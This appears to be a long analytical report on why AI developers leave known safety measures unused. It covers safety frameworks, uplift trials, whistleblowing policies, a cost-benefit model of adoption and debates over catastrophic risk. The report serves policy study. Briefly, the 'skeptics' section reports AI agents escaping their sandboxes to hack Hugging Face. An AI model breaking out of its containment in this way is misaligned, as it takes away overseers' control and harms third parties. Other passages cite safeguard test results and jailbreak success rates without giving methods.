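# Why AI developers leave known safety measures unused

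## What counts as a known safety measure left unused

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from enormous collections of text, images and code and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating other programs for a user. A small number of companies build the most capable ones. These companies differ considerably in their precautions against serious harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Some lack precautions that others with similarly capable models use every day. The possible reasons range from disbelief in the danger to a shortage of staff. Anyone weighing these reasons first needs a way to tell whether a company has left a measure unused. This takes some care because a company can lack a measure in several ways.

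### The developers and their models

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. The American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). China has DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM), and France has Mistral. These are the nine companies graded in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The seven outside experts who did the grading gave none of them an overall grade above C+.

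Some of the nine are better described as fast followers, which reproduce leading capabilities some months after the leaders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on cyberattack tasks as the best closed models had done four to seven months earlier. For comparable models from the first nine months of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

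GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, which matters for nearly every measure below. A model's weights are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Outside researchers can then study it closely, and a few companies are less likely to control the technology. But the developer can never recall the model or see what people do with their copies, and users can switch off the filters around it or retrain it until it stops refusing requests.

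### The measures

Some measures show what a model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The testers have to work hard to draw out the model's full ability, since a half-hearted test makes a dangerous model look harmless. In a human uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. The difference in their results is the uplift. In external pre-release testing, a developer gives independent experts access to a model before the public gets it. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a recent case in which OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities.

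Other measures are barriers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor for misuse. They layer these safeguards so that if an attempt gets past one, another may still stop it. Protecting model weights from theft is a different kind of barrier. It requires ordinary, expensive computer security, and it matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

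Companies can use test results to decide which barriers a model needs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A safety framework is a company's published policy setting out in advance which test results call for more safeguards. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a paper from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, the core parts of a framework are a list of key risks, thresholds of capability that trigger more scrutiny or more safeguards, and assessments to tell whether a model has reached them. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twenty companies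 had promised to publish one and twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

The last two measures concern what happens when something goes wrong. A whistleblowing policy sets out how and with whom employees can raise safety concerns, and what protects them from retaliation. Publishing it lets staff and outsiders judge whether it offers real protection. Incident reporting means telling governments, and sometimes other developers, about serious failures or misuse. The United States is still setting up its system for this. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a new federal task force had given Emil Michael the job of establishing reporting mechanisms.

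Laws have begun to cover some of these practices. California's SB 53 contains reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, and the European Union's Code of Practice covers model evaluation, security and incident reporting for the companies that sign it, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (METR, 2026). But in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary.

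### Known, available, unused

A safety measure is *known* when someone has described it publicly and at least one comparable developer already uses it. A comparable developer is one whose models have similar capabilities and reach users in a similar way. This definition excludes rivals' trade secrets and the many research proposals that no company has tried to run at scale.

This is a fairly low bar, since a measure needs a record of use but not proof that it works. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, begins by observing that developers rely more and more on safeguards but have no agreed way to judge whether they are effective or how they compare between models.

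A known measure is *available* to a developer if the developer could apply it to the models it makes, in the way it releases them, using published methods or help it could hire. A measure can be available even to a small company that would find it expensive or has too few safety staff to carry it out now. Expense and lack of staff are two possible explanations for why developers leave measures unused, and defining "available" as "affordable" would rule out both by definition.

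A measure is *unused* at a given date if the developer is not applying it to the models it is meant for. A developer's silence about a measure is poor evidence that it is unused. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company that publishes nothing about weight security may have excellent security or none. Where publication is itself the measure, as with safety frameworks and public whistleblowing policies, outsiders can check whether the developer has published.

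### Four forms of non-adoption

In the simplest case, the developer never adopted the measure. METR's December 2025 list of companies with a safety framework did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai or Mistral, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging each of them to publish a full one.

A developer can also withdraw a measure it once had, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did when they weakened or dropped promises to pause under certain conditions. A temporary lapse is easy to mistake for a withdrawal. The winter edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, marked Anthropic down because its latest round of risk assessment contained no human uplift trial. Anthropic reported uplift testing again in 2026, so one missing trial was not enough to show that the company had given up the practice.

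Other measures exist only on paper. xAI's safety framework sets thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure in it that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The text of Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticize it). An employee deciding whether to speak up would presumably give more weight to that enforcement than to the policy's text.

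Partial adoption is the most common form and the hardest to judge, as whistleblowing policies again show. In November 2025 Anthropic had internal channels for safety concerns, with confidentiality protections, but no public-facing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). *AI Companies*, an undated table from the whistleblower support group AIWI, lists OpenAI's policy as public and those of Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral as not public. Anthropic later prepared to publish its policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, so its entry may well be out of date. All of these companies have some whistleblowing measures in place. Almost any developer falls short of the ideal version of almost any measure, so judging them against the ideal would make nearly all of them partial adopters. The standard therefore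 has to be what a comparable developer does. Because OpenAI published its policy, the companies that had not published theirs count as partial adopters. No company in the table disclosed the outcomes of its whistleblowing cases, so by the same standard that omission does not count as non-adoption.

### Hard cases

Some safety measures achieve little unless every developer adopts them. A developer might argue that its own safeguards change nothing, because someone its model refuses can turn to a model with weaker safeguards. That may be a good reason for omitting them, but they still count as known measures left unused, because other developers run them. A coordinated pause fails this test of use. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for an option to slow or stop development, on the condition, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, that well-resourced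 companies in several countries stop at the same time and on verifiable terms. Nobody has ever operated such an arrangement, and no single developer can be said to have left it unused.

The other difficult case is a measure that suits a closed model but not an open one. Input and output filters run on the developer's servers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run it without those servers, so the developer cannot apply filters like Anthropic's to their copies, and the lack of filters there does not count as a measure left unused. The developer can still apply filters when it offers the same model through its own website. Open-weight developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, which is at present the protection that users find hardest to undo, and test before release what the model would do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. Few developers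 run that test. An open-weight developer should be compared with other open-weight developers that take these steps.

It seems better to treat the choice between open and closed weights as given and to ask which protections a developer uses within it. Keeping weights closed is publicly described and widely used, so the definition, read literally, could include it as a safety measure. But then every open release would count as leaving a known measure unused, which would settle by definition the dispute over whether the benefits of openness outweigh the loss of control.

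### Evidence that the gap exists

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two were strong and two were weak, and that defenses already running at peer companies would fix the weaknesses. Alongside the comparison, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which specifies what a frontier model should be able to withstand and draws only on defenses that other developers have in production. The standard therefore comes close to a test for known measures left unused, since a model that fails it lacks a defense its peers have. A model that passes may still be insecure, because the standard is a minimum and the testers tried a representative set of attacks, not every one.

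FAR.AI goes on to call security today "a choice, not a limit of technology". The evidence shows that technology is not the limit, but the tests can't establish that poor security is a choice, because they measure models, not what happened inside the companies. FAR.AI says the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, and a developer that started late or could not hire the people it needed would produce the same poor result as one that did not care.

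The models in that comparison now have successors, but the unevenness remains. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has results from mid-November 2026 for new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded several times as often against one model as against the other, though both rates were low. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The lack of a developer-run server cannot explain all of those differences, because a model's behavior as an agent depends heavily on its training, which open-weight developers control as fully as closed developers do.

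The best evidence on whether this gap leads to actual harm is expert judgement. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. In the summary of their joint statement, they concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In the body, they wrote more guardedly that *some* incidents *likely* could have been prevented using careful prompting, further training, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring. Their clearest example is the spread of fake sexual images of real people. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse to make such images. Some of the images came from commercial services with no effective safeguard, and much of the rest came from openly downloadable models. Claims about what would have prevented an incident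 always benefit from hindsight, but in this case other companies already had a working safeguard in place.

Leaving a known measure unused is not necessarily wrong. The measure can take more money or effort than it is worth, or cover a risk that the developer already handles in another way. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers that also applies to companies. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. A human uplift trial, for example, takes months and needs many participants. If a quick test already shows that a model cannot get through the basic steps of a laboratory protocol, the developer has a good reason to skip the trial, at least until the next model.

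## How to tell one cause from another

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the joint statement from the Singapore meeting, says that better methods alone will not close the gap. It also calls for stronger incentives and accountability, so that developers adopt existing practices. This is sensible if developers lack a reason to act. It would do much less for a company that wants to protect its model weights but cannot find security engineers, or for one whose leaders think the danger is imaginary. To tell these situations apart, it helps to work out what has to be true before a company adopts a measure.

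### Six conditions

A developer adopts a safety measure only when six conditions hold together. Each cause of non-adoption is the failure of one condition.

| What must be true | Cause if it fails | Would the developer adopt the measure if... |
|---|---|---|
| It believes the harm is likely and serious enough to act on | Disbelief | ...it took the risk seriously? |
| It believes the measure would reduce the risk enough | Doubt about efficacy | ...it trusted the measure to work? |
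| It finds the benefit worth what the measure would cost even without rivals | Direct cost | ...the measure were free and caused no delay? |
| It can bear the loss to rivals that skip the measure | Race pressure | ...every rival adopted it too? |
| It has no objection of principle | Ideological objection | ...its leaders dropped the objection? |
| It is able to carry the measure out | Capacity gap | ...it had the staff, tools and internal authority? |

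Each question in the last column is a version of the counterfactual test, which checks whether the developer would adopt the measure if one supposed cause disappeared and everything else stayed the same.

Research on why businesses break rules uses similar conditions. In *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, a paper for the OECD, Braithwaite (1993) treats obeying a law as requiring a business to understand it, believe in it, regard the procedures behind it as fair and be able to afford compliance. Braithwaite separates belief in a law's aim from belief in its rules, because a business can accept either one and reject the other. A truck driver who takes the required rest breaks but thinks he can drive well after all-night parties follows the rules without sharing their aim, and is still a danger. A business that shares the aim but dislikes the rules may find a better way to achieve it.

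The same division helps to distinguish disbelief in a risk from doubt that a measure works. A developer that accepts the risk but doubts that one measure works has a reason to try another. If it hasn't tried another, such doubt is a less convincing explanation, unless the developer thinks that nothing would work.

Direct cost and race pressure are also easy to confuse, since both can show up as lost revenue. A developer with no competitors would still pay for salaries and computing time during a month of extra testing, and would lose a month's income from the new model. These are all direct costs. If customers sign with a rival during that month and never come back, the loss of their business is due to race pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses the example of a developer that delays a release for testing and loses market share to less cautious competitors.

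A capacity gap is a separate cause, though many accounts treat it as a kind of cost. Parker and Nielsen's chapter *Compliance*, which draws fourteen questions for regulators from the research, groups money, time and expertise under "capacity to comply". For AI developers it seems better to keep money separate, because a company with billions of dollars can still have a safety team that lacks the authority to delay a release, or staff who have gradually come to treat known hazards as routine. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces this gradual change in earlier technological disasters.

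### The costs and benefits as a formula

Belief, efficacy, cost and competition are matters of degree, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A simple formula makes the trade-off visible. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. A developer adopts a measure if

**p × e × L > c + r**

where

- **p** is the probability of the harm, as the developer sees it;
- **e** is the share of that risk the developer thinks the measure would remove;
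- **L** is the loss the developer counts as its own if the harm happens;
- **c** is the direct cost;
- **r** is the loss to rivals.

In the formula, disbelief can appear as a low p or a low L, and doubt about efficacy appears as a low e. The formula leaves out objections of principle and capacity gaps because either can block a measure regardless of the numbers.

L is usually smaller than the total harm. It includes the company's losses from lawsuits and departing customers, plus whatever weight its leaders give to harm to strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many AI harms fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, the person shown in them suffers much of the harm. Managers may also give less than full weight to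 the company's own losses. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, managers' incentives probably favor short-term revenue growth over long-term safety.

Concern for reputation can instead encourage developers to use safety measures. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that a risky release could damage users' trust, which would raise L in the formula. Customers who prefer a careful supplier would also reduce r, perhaps to below zero. Even so, the report predicted that companies would invest too little in safety, because the costs are immediate and the benefits uncertain. It relied on economic theory and studies of other fields, since direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

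Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious incident at 0.5%, counts an incident as a $10 billion loss, and thinks a certain measure would remove 40% of the risk. The measure is then worth 0.005 × 0.4 × $10 billion, or $20 million. It would cost $8 million to build and run, and the developer expects that using it would lose another $15 million to less careful rivals. The total cost is $23 million, so the developer doesn't use the measure.

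If the incident would cost the world $100 billion, the measure is worth $200 million to the world, almost nine times what the developer would give up. The developer still declines because it counts only a tenth of the harm as its own.

### Why several causes can each be "the" cause

The example is close to the line, and a change in any one of the five quantities would be enough to reverse the decision.

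| Quantity | Value now | The developer adopts if it is | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (probability of harm) | 0.5% | above 0.575% | up more than 15% |
| e (share of risk removed) | 40% | above 46% | up more than 15% |
| L (loss counted as its own) | $10 billion | above $11.5 billion | up more than 15% |
| c (direct cost) | $8 million | below $5 million | down more than 37.5% |
| r (loss to rivals) | $15 million | below $12 million | down more than 20% |

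If r disappears, the developer compares $20 million with $8 million and adopts the measure. If p doubles, it compares $40 million with $23 million and also adopts it. An executive who blames competition and a critic who says the company underrates the danger are therefore both right, even if they disagree with each other.

The dominant cause is the obstacle that would be easiest to change by enough to flip the decision. The percentages in the table don't settle which one that is, because some changes of 15% are much harder to bring about than others. Nobody can estimate the probability of a rare disaster precisely enough to tell 0.5% from 0.575%, so one alarming test result might raise the leaders' estimate, p, by that much. But if they have already explained away several such results, their estimate may not move at all. The loss to rivals could fall by far more than 20% in a week if the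 main competitor announced the same measure. Cutting the direct cost by over a third would be difficult if most of it is salaries. Whether disbelief or race pressure is dominant here depends on how the leaders respond to evidence and what their rivals are about to do.

The answer can be much clearer further from the line. If the developer puts the probability at 0.1%, the measure is worth only $4 million to it. Without any competition, the measure would still have a direct cost of $8 million, so the developer would still decline it. Even a measure that removed the whole risk would be worth only $10 million, against a cost of $23 million. An executive at this company who blamed competition for the decision would be wrong, though perhaps sincere.

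The counterfactual test can also miss causes when each is enough on its own to keep a measure unused. For example, a company's leaders may dismiss the threat of stolen model weights, and the company may also have no security staff. Hiring staff would change nothing because the leaders wouldn't approve the work, and persuading the leaders would change nothing, at least at first, because nobody could do the work. The test therefore seems to rule out both causes unless one imagines removing them together.

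In practice one change often leads to another. Leaders who came to believe in the threat, for example, would presumably start hiring. Parker and Nielsen stress such interactions and recommend going through all fourteen of their questions, though they expect a few factors to stand out in any particular case. They built their list on an earlier Dutch one, whose designers advised using it on a single group and one or more very specific obligations at a time. The same narrow focus makes sense for AI, because a developer might skip human uplift trials because of the expense and reject some output filters on principle. There may be no single reason why a company is careless.

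A developer's reason for leaving a safety measure unused can also change. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe a review of 33 long-term studies of corporate offending, some of which found change over time as well as stability. Outside events may lead some companies to stop offending while others carry on. An AI developer's situation can change faster, since a single model release can turn a follower into a leader with more to lose.

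### Kagan and Scholz's three types of firm

Government inspectors faced the same problem of telling causes apart long before AI companies existed. In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who had interviewed American regulators and businesses, described three types of firm that break rules. Almond and Gray (2017), in *Frontline Safety*, call the study a classic.

*Amoral calculators* break a rule when they expect to gain more than they would lose from the penalty. The regulator should deter them with inspections and penalties large enough to make violations unprofitable. *Political citizens* are generally willing to obey the law but resist rules they consider unreasonable. The regulator should negotiate with them, explaining the rule and adjusting it where their objection is sound. *Organizationally incompetent* firms break rules because they are poorly managed or don't understand what the rules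 require, so they need education.

Kagan and Scholz warned that a response designed for one type of firm does harm when used on another type. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) gives examples of two such mistakes. Inspectors who enforce every technicality can alienate a firm that was willing to cooperate. Inspectors who are too trusting get cheated, and many American workplace-safety inspectors said this had happened to them at least once.

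The three types cover all six causes. Direct cost and race pressure fit the amoral calculator, and a capacity gap fits the incompetent firm. The political citizen covers the other three, since a firm can find a rule unreasonable because it sees no danger, because it thinks the rule won't work, or because the rule conflicts with its principles. These three need to be separated for AI developers, because new evidence about biological weapons might persuade a company that had thought the risk remote, but would not persuade one that objects to any central control over what people can ask a model.

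The calculator is also a rather loose fit for a developer under race pressure. Scholz (1984) cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked on American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20 percent of firms will obey any rule, 5 percent will always disobey, and the other 75 percent will obey if the threat to punish that 5 percent is convincing. These figures are a practitioner's impression. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, calls them an "oft-quoted aphorism" and complains that corporate law enforcement still relies too much on hunches. But AI has familiar examples of Bowles's 75 percent, developers that would accept a measure if they could be sure their rivals had to accept it too. Calling such a developer amoral would miss its need for that assurance.

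Kagan and Scholz's typology explains violations of the law, so it fits AI developers worst where no law requires the safety measure. A developer that runs no human uplift trials, for example, may not have broken any law. If so, there is no legal penalty to raise, and a calculating company weighs lawsuits, customers and rivals instead. *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat et al., 2024) separates compliance with the law from conduct that goes beyond it. The typology applies more directly to compliance, such as reporting under California's SB 53.

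Future laws may matter too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle AI's risks, found many papers in which the expectation of regulation influenced companies before any enforcement began. It also warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up the committees and paperwork a regulator wants without changing what it does.

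Almond and Gray object that research of this kind treats a firm as a single actor with one set of interests. An AI company might have a chief executive who rejects a measure on principle, a sales team worried about a rival's launch and a safety team too small to do the work. The formula has the same weakness, because it contains only one p, while people at the company may hold very different views of the risk. The relevant p is that of whoever can approve or block the measure, and outsiders often don't know who that is.

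A deeper objection is that companies may not weigh costs and benefits at all. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, accepts that some do. Ford's executives, for example, compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with the value of the lives a redesign would save. But Vaughan also cites Peter Grabosky's study of 17 cases of misconduct, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. All 17 concerned public bodies, so the proportion may differ among for-profit companies. Other research that Vaughan reviews suggests that managers mostly follow routines and settle for what seems good enough, and that they sometimes come up with their reasons afterwards.

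The formula can help predict which changes would alter the outcome, even though it shouldn't be read as a description of how executives think. Its failed predictions are also informative. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, reports that American workplaces became safer after inspectors fined them, but the size of the fine made little difference. If managers had been weighing penalties against costs, larger fines should have worked better. Scholz attributes the improvement to inspections with penalties, which draw busy managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked and would want to fix.

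Managers like these had not considered the probability of an accident, so they had not judged it to be low. An AI developer could likewise leave a measure unused without anyone deciding against it. The counterfactual question is then whether the company would adopt the measure if someone with authority had to decide. If it would, the cause is a capacity gap, because raising the matter was nobody's job.

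## Disbelief in catastrophic risk

Several prominent people in AI have thought about catastrophe at length and dismissed it, unlike managers who have never thought about a danger and may act once somebody points it out. Some think a catastrophe is very unlikely, and some think it is far off. Others think people could manage it, or that their own model adds little to the danger. A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others, and each would give a developer a reason to skip different measures.

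| Belief | What it could justify skipping | What it gives no reason to skip |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is very unlikely | Tests and barriers aimed only at that catastrophe, such as uplift trials for biological weapons | Protection against everyday misuse, such as fraud |
| It is far off | Expensive barriers on today's models | Regular capability tests, and a framework for when the results change |
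| It would be manageable | Long delays and tight restrictions before release | Monitoring, incident reporting and the ability to withdraw a model |
| Our model adds little | Safeguards stricter than those on comparable models | Tests of whether the model really is no more capable than the others |

The belief that danger is far off is a poor excuse for having no safety framework. A company that expects no serious danger before 2040 can promise strict protections at a threshold it doesn't expect to reach for years, and the promise requires very little of it today. The belief that a catastrophe would be manageable is hard to reconcile with releasing open weights, because the developer can't take them back.

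The argument that one's own model adds little risk is most plausible for a fast follower, a company that quickly matches what the leading developers have built. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, came close to making this argument when he warned a French inquiry against letting the army depend on Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, Mensch claimed that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws. If he is right, Mistral's models may add little to the existing danger, but they would also be comparable to Mythos at finding flaws, which makes Anthropic's precautions a fair standard for Mistral. A model with no new capabilities can also give many more people access to existing ones if anyone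 can download it.

### The skeptics' case

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's models. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about AI, but LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, is not.

박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's models aren't smart enough to control humanity. He said that outside mathematics and software, they mostly reproduce knowledge that people have already accumulated. They don't understand the real world well enough, and he thinks that will take a new kind of system. He also expects progress to come gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take charge. In the meantime,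 he said, developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers, and with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

LeCun also has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents got out of control, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun says the agents did what people asked them to do, and blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have kept the agents away from outside systems.

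This case gives developers a weaker excuse than it may seem. LeCun makes an exception for software, and breaking into a computer is a software task, so these doubts about AI's abilities apply much more to a takeover than to cyberattacks. The explanation of the July incident is that a developer did not use ordinary security properly, and a company that accepted it would build better sandboxes. The comparison with jets likewise assumes that someone sets safety standards and that developers meet them.

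Mensch has been more dismissive. In *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024), he called the fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, "very religious". "I'm a strong atheist," he said. "So I don't believe in AGI." In a 2024 interview cited by the Future of Life Institute, he said there was little scientific evidence for existential risk, or for the claim that language models could help produce biological weapons. In February 2026 he called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". He thinks the biggest near-term risk is AI's influence on how people think and vote.

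By September Mensch's emphasis had changed somewhat. He told CNBC that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", but also said that agents with many tools can behave unexpectedly and that companies need systems to contain them. Constantin (2026) adds in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral gives its business customers monitoring for their agents and has no plans to slow down its own development. So Mistral accepts at least one risk that calls for safety measures, though its chief executive rejects the more extreme risks.

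Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan differ from these skeptics, though they are sometimes grouped with them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will do more than those improvements to set the pace of AI's effects. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers, and the three plan to repeat the exercise with newer models.

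They disagree with the AI companies mainly about where to put the defenses. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of protections, of which aligning the models is only one. They think the most neglected protection is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and that it must become central. This broad range still includes the developer's own defenses, so a developer would be misreading the argument if it took it as permission to leave safety to hospitals, banks and governments. Hospitals and banks also prepare better if they know what new models can do, so developers have a reason to test their models and report incidents.

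### What researchers think the probability is

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers, using four questions across the survey to ask how likely outcomes like human extinction were. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the median answer as 5%, with 10% for one of the questions. The survey is old by the standards of AI and predates the incidents that LeCun was asked about. A smaller survey in February 2026 covered 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, whose median estimate was 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. People tend to choose that work because they think the risk is high, so their answers are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

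Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the AI Impacts survey and connects it with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear war. Critics say that speculation about such threats draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A more basic problem is that nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Expertise in building neural networks may not help much with such predictions, and the survey's 5% estimate is better evidence of what researchers believe than of the risk itself.

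Even so, a developer that accepted the figure would find it hard to justify skipping a cheap measure. The hypothetical developer above counted a disaster as a $10 billion loss, and its safety measure would cost $23 million in total. If the probability of disaster is 5%, the measure is worth adopting if it removes more than 4.6% of the risk. A developer that declined would have to think that the researchers were badly wrong or that the measure did almost nothing. It could also argue that a 5% chance over a century means a much smaller chance over the next few years, but that argument relies on the belief that danger is far off.

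In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that uncertainty is a reason for precaution unless someone has a good argument that the danger isn't real. This is a reasonable reply to people who are unconvinced but have no such argument, though a skeptic could call it a demand to prove a negative.

 It has less force against a developer that accepts the danger and thinks its own model makes no difference to it.

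### Does disbelief explain the missing measures?

The claim that developers skip safety measures because they don't believe in the risk depends on four premises:

1. The people who decide at the company think a catastrophe too unlikely, distant or small to act on.
2. The measures the company lacks are mainly protections against catastrophe.
3. The company would adopt them if those people changed their minds.
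4. No other obstacle would be enough to stop it.

Mistral fits the claim better than any other developer. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies in summer 2026 and found it the most dismissive of frontier risk. Mensch's public statements suggest that he doesn't believe in at least the most extreme risks. But Mistral's models also do badly on general safety benchmarks, which cover many ordinary harms, and thinking that extinction is science fiction is no reason to neglect those. Mistral is also still raising money for the computing power to train bigger models, so cost or lack of staff might keep it from adopting more safety measures even if Mensch changed his mind.

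xAI is a much worse fit. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, report that Elon Musk, who runs it, has warned about the risks of increasingly powerful AI and agreed on the need to pace its development. Yet xAI also received a failing grade, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

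Disbelief doesn't explain the leading companies' behavior either. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to improve their models more slowly. According to *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Saillofest, 2026), one of the company's leading engineers puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming years above 10%. Anthropic still weakened its promise to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have also called for caution, weakened theirs too.

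There is some evidence that these warnings are sincere, although Mensch's talk of distraction implies otherwise. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, says employees there "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, rejects that prediction. But he writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that Coxon is presumably in a position to say what people at the two companies commonly think. LeCun calls Amodei "deluded", which also assumes that the fear is sincere.

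Belief in the risk may still lead developers to adopt precautions that demand less of them than a pause would, though nine companies are too few to establish this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades in the index, and in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. Pausing the whole company would be a far greater sacrifice than cancelling one release.

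### Meta before and after

Meta is the closest thing to an experiment, because its AI leadership changed. LeCun, its chief AI scientist for years, has left, and Alexandr Wang, who joined in 2025, now leads its AI work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted after these changes.

Meta also changed its practices. It published a safety framework with more detail on how its models could cause harm, including provisions on loss of control, and ran more internal and external evaluations. Its rewards for outsiders who find flaws in its systems now cover catastrophic risks. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that in December 2025 Meta was the only American company that did not answer the institute's survey. Meta answered the next one.

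New leadership is only one possible explanation. Legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, and Anthropic and OpenAI also updated their frameworks in this period without replacing their chief executives. Meta gave the reviewers more information by answering the survey, so some of its improvement may come from disclosing things it already did. It also rose from sixth place to fourth partly because xAI and Z.ai got lower grades than before. LeCun's job title doesn't show that he ever decided which tests Meta ran.

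However, Meta also weakened its promise to pause, and the reviewers judged its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. These risks are standard examples of catastrophic misuse, so leaders who had fully changed their minds would probably have addressed them first. A trade association that Meta belongs to also opposed an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety. The change of leadership may well have helped, but the evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the new laws.

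### Belief shaped by interest

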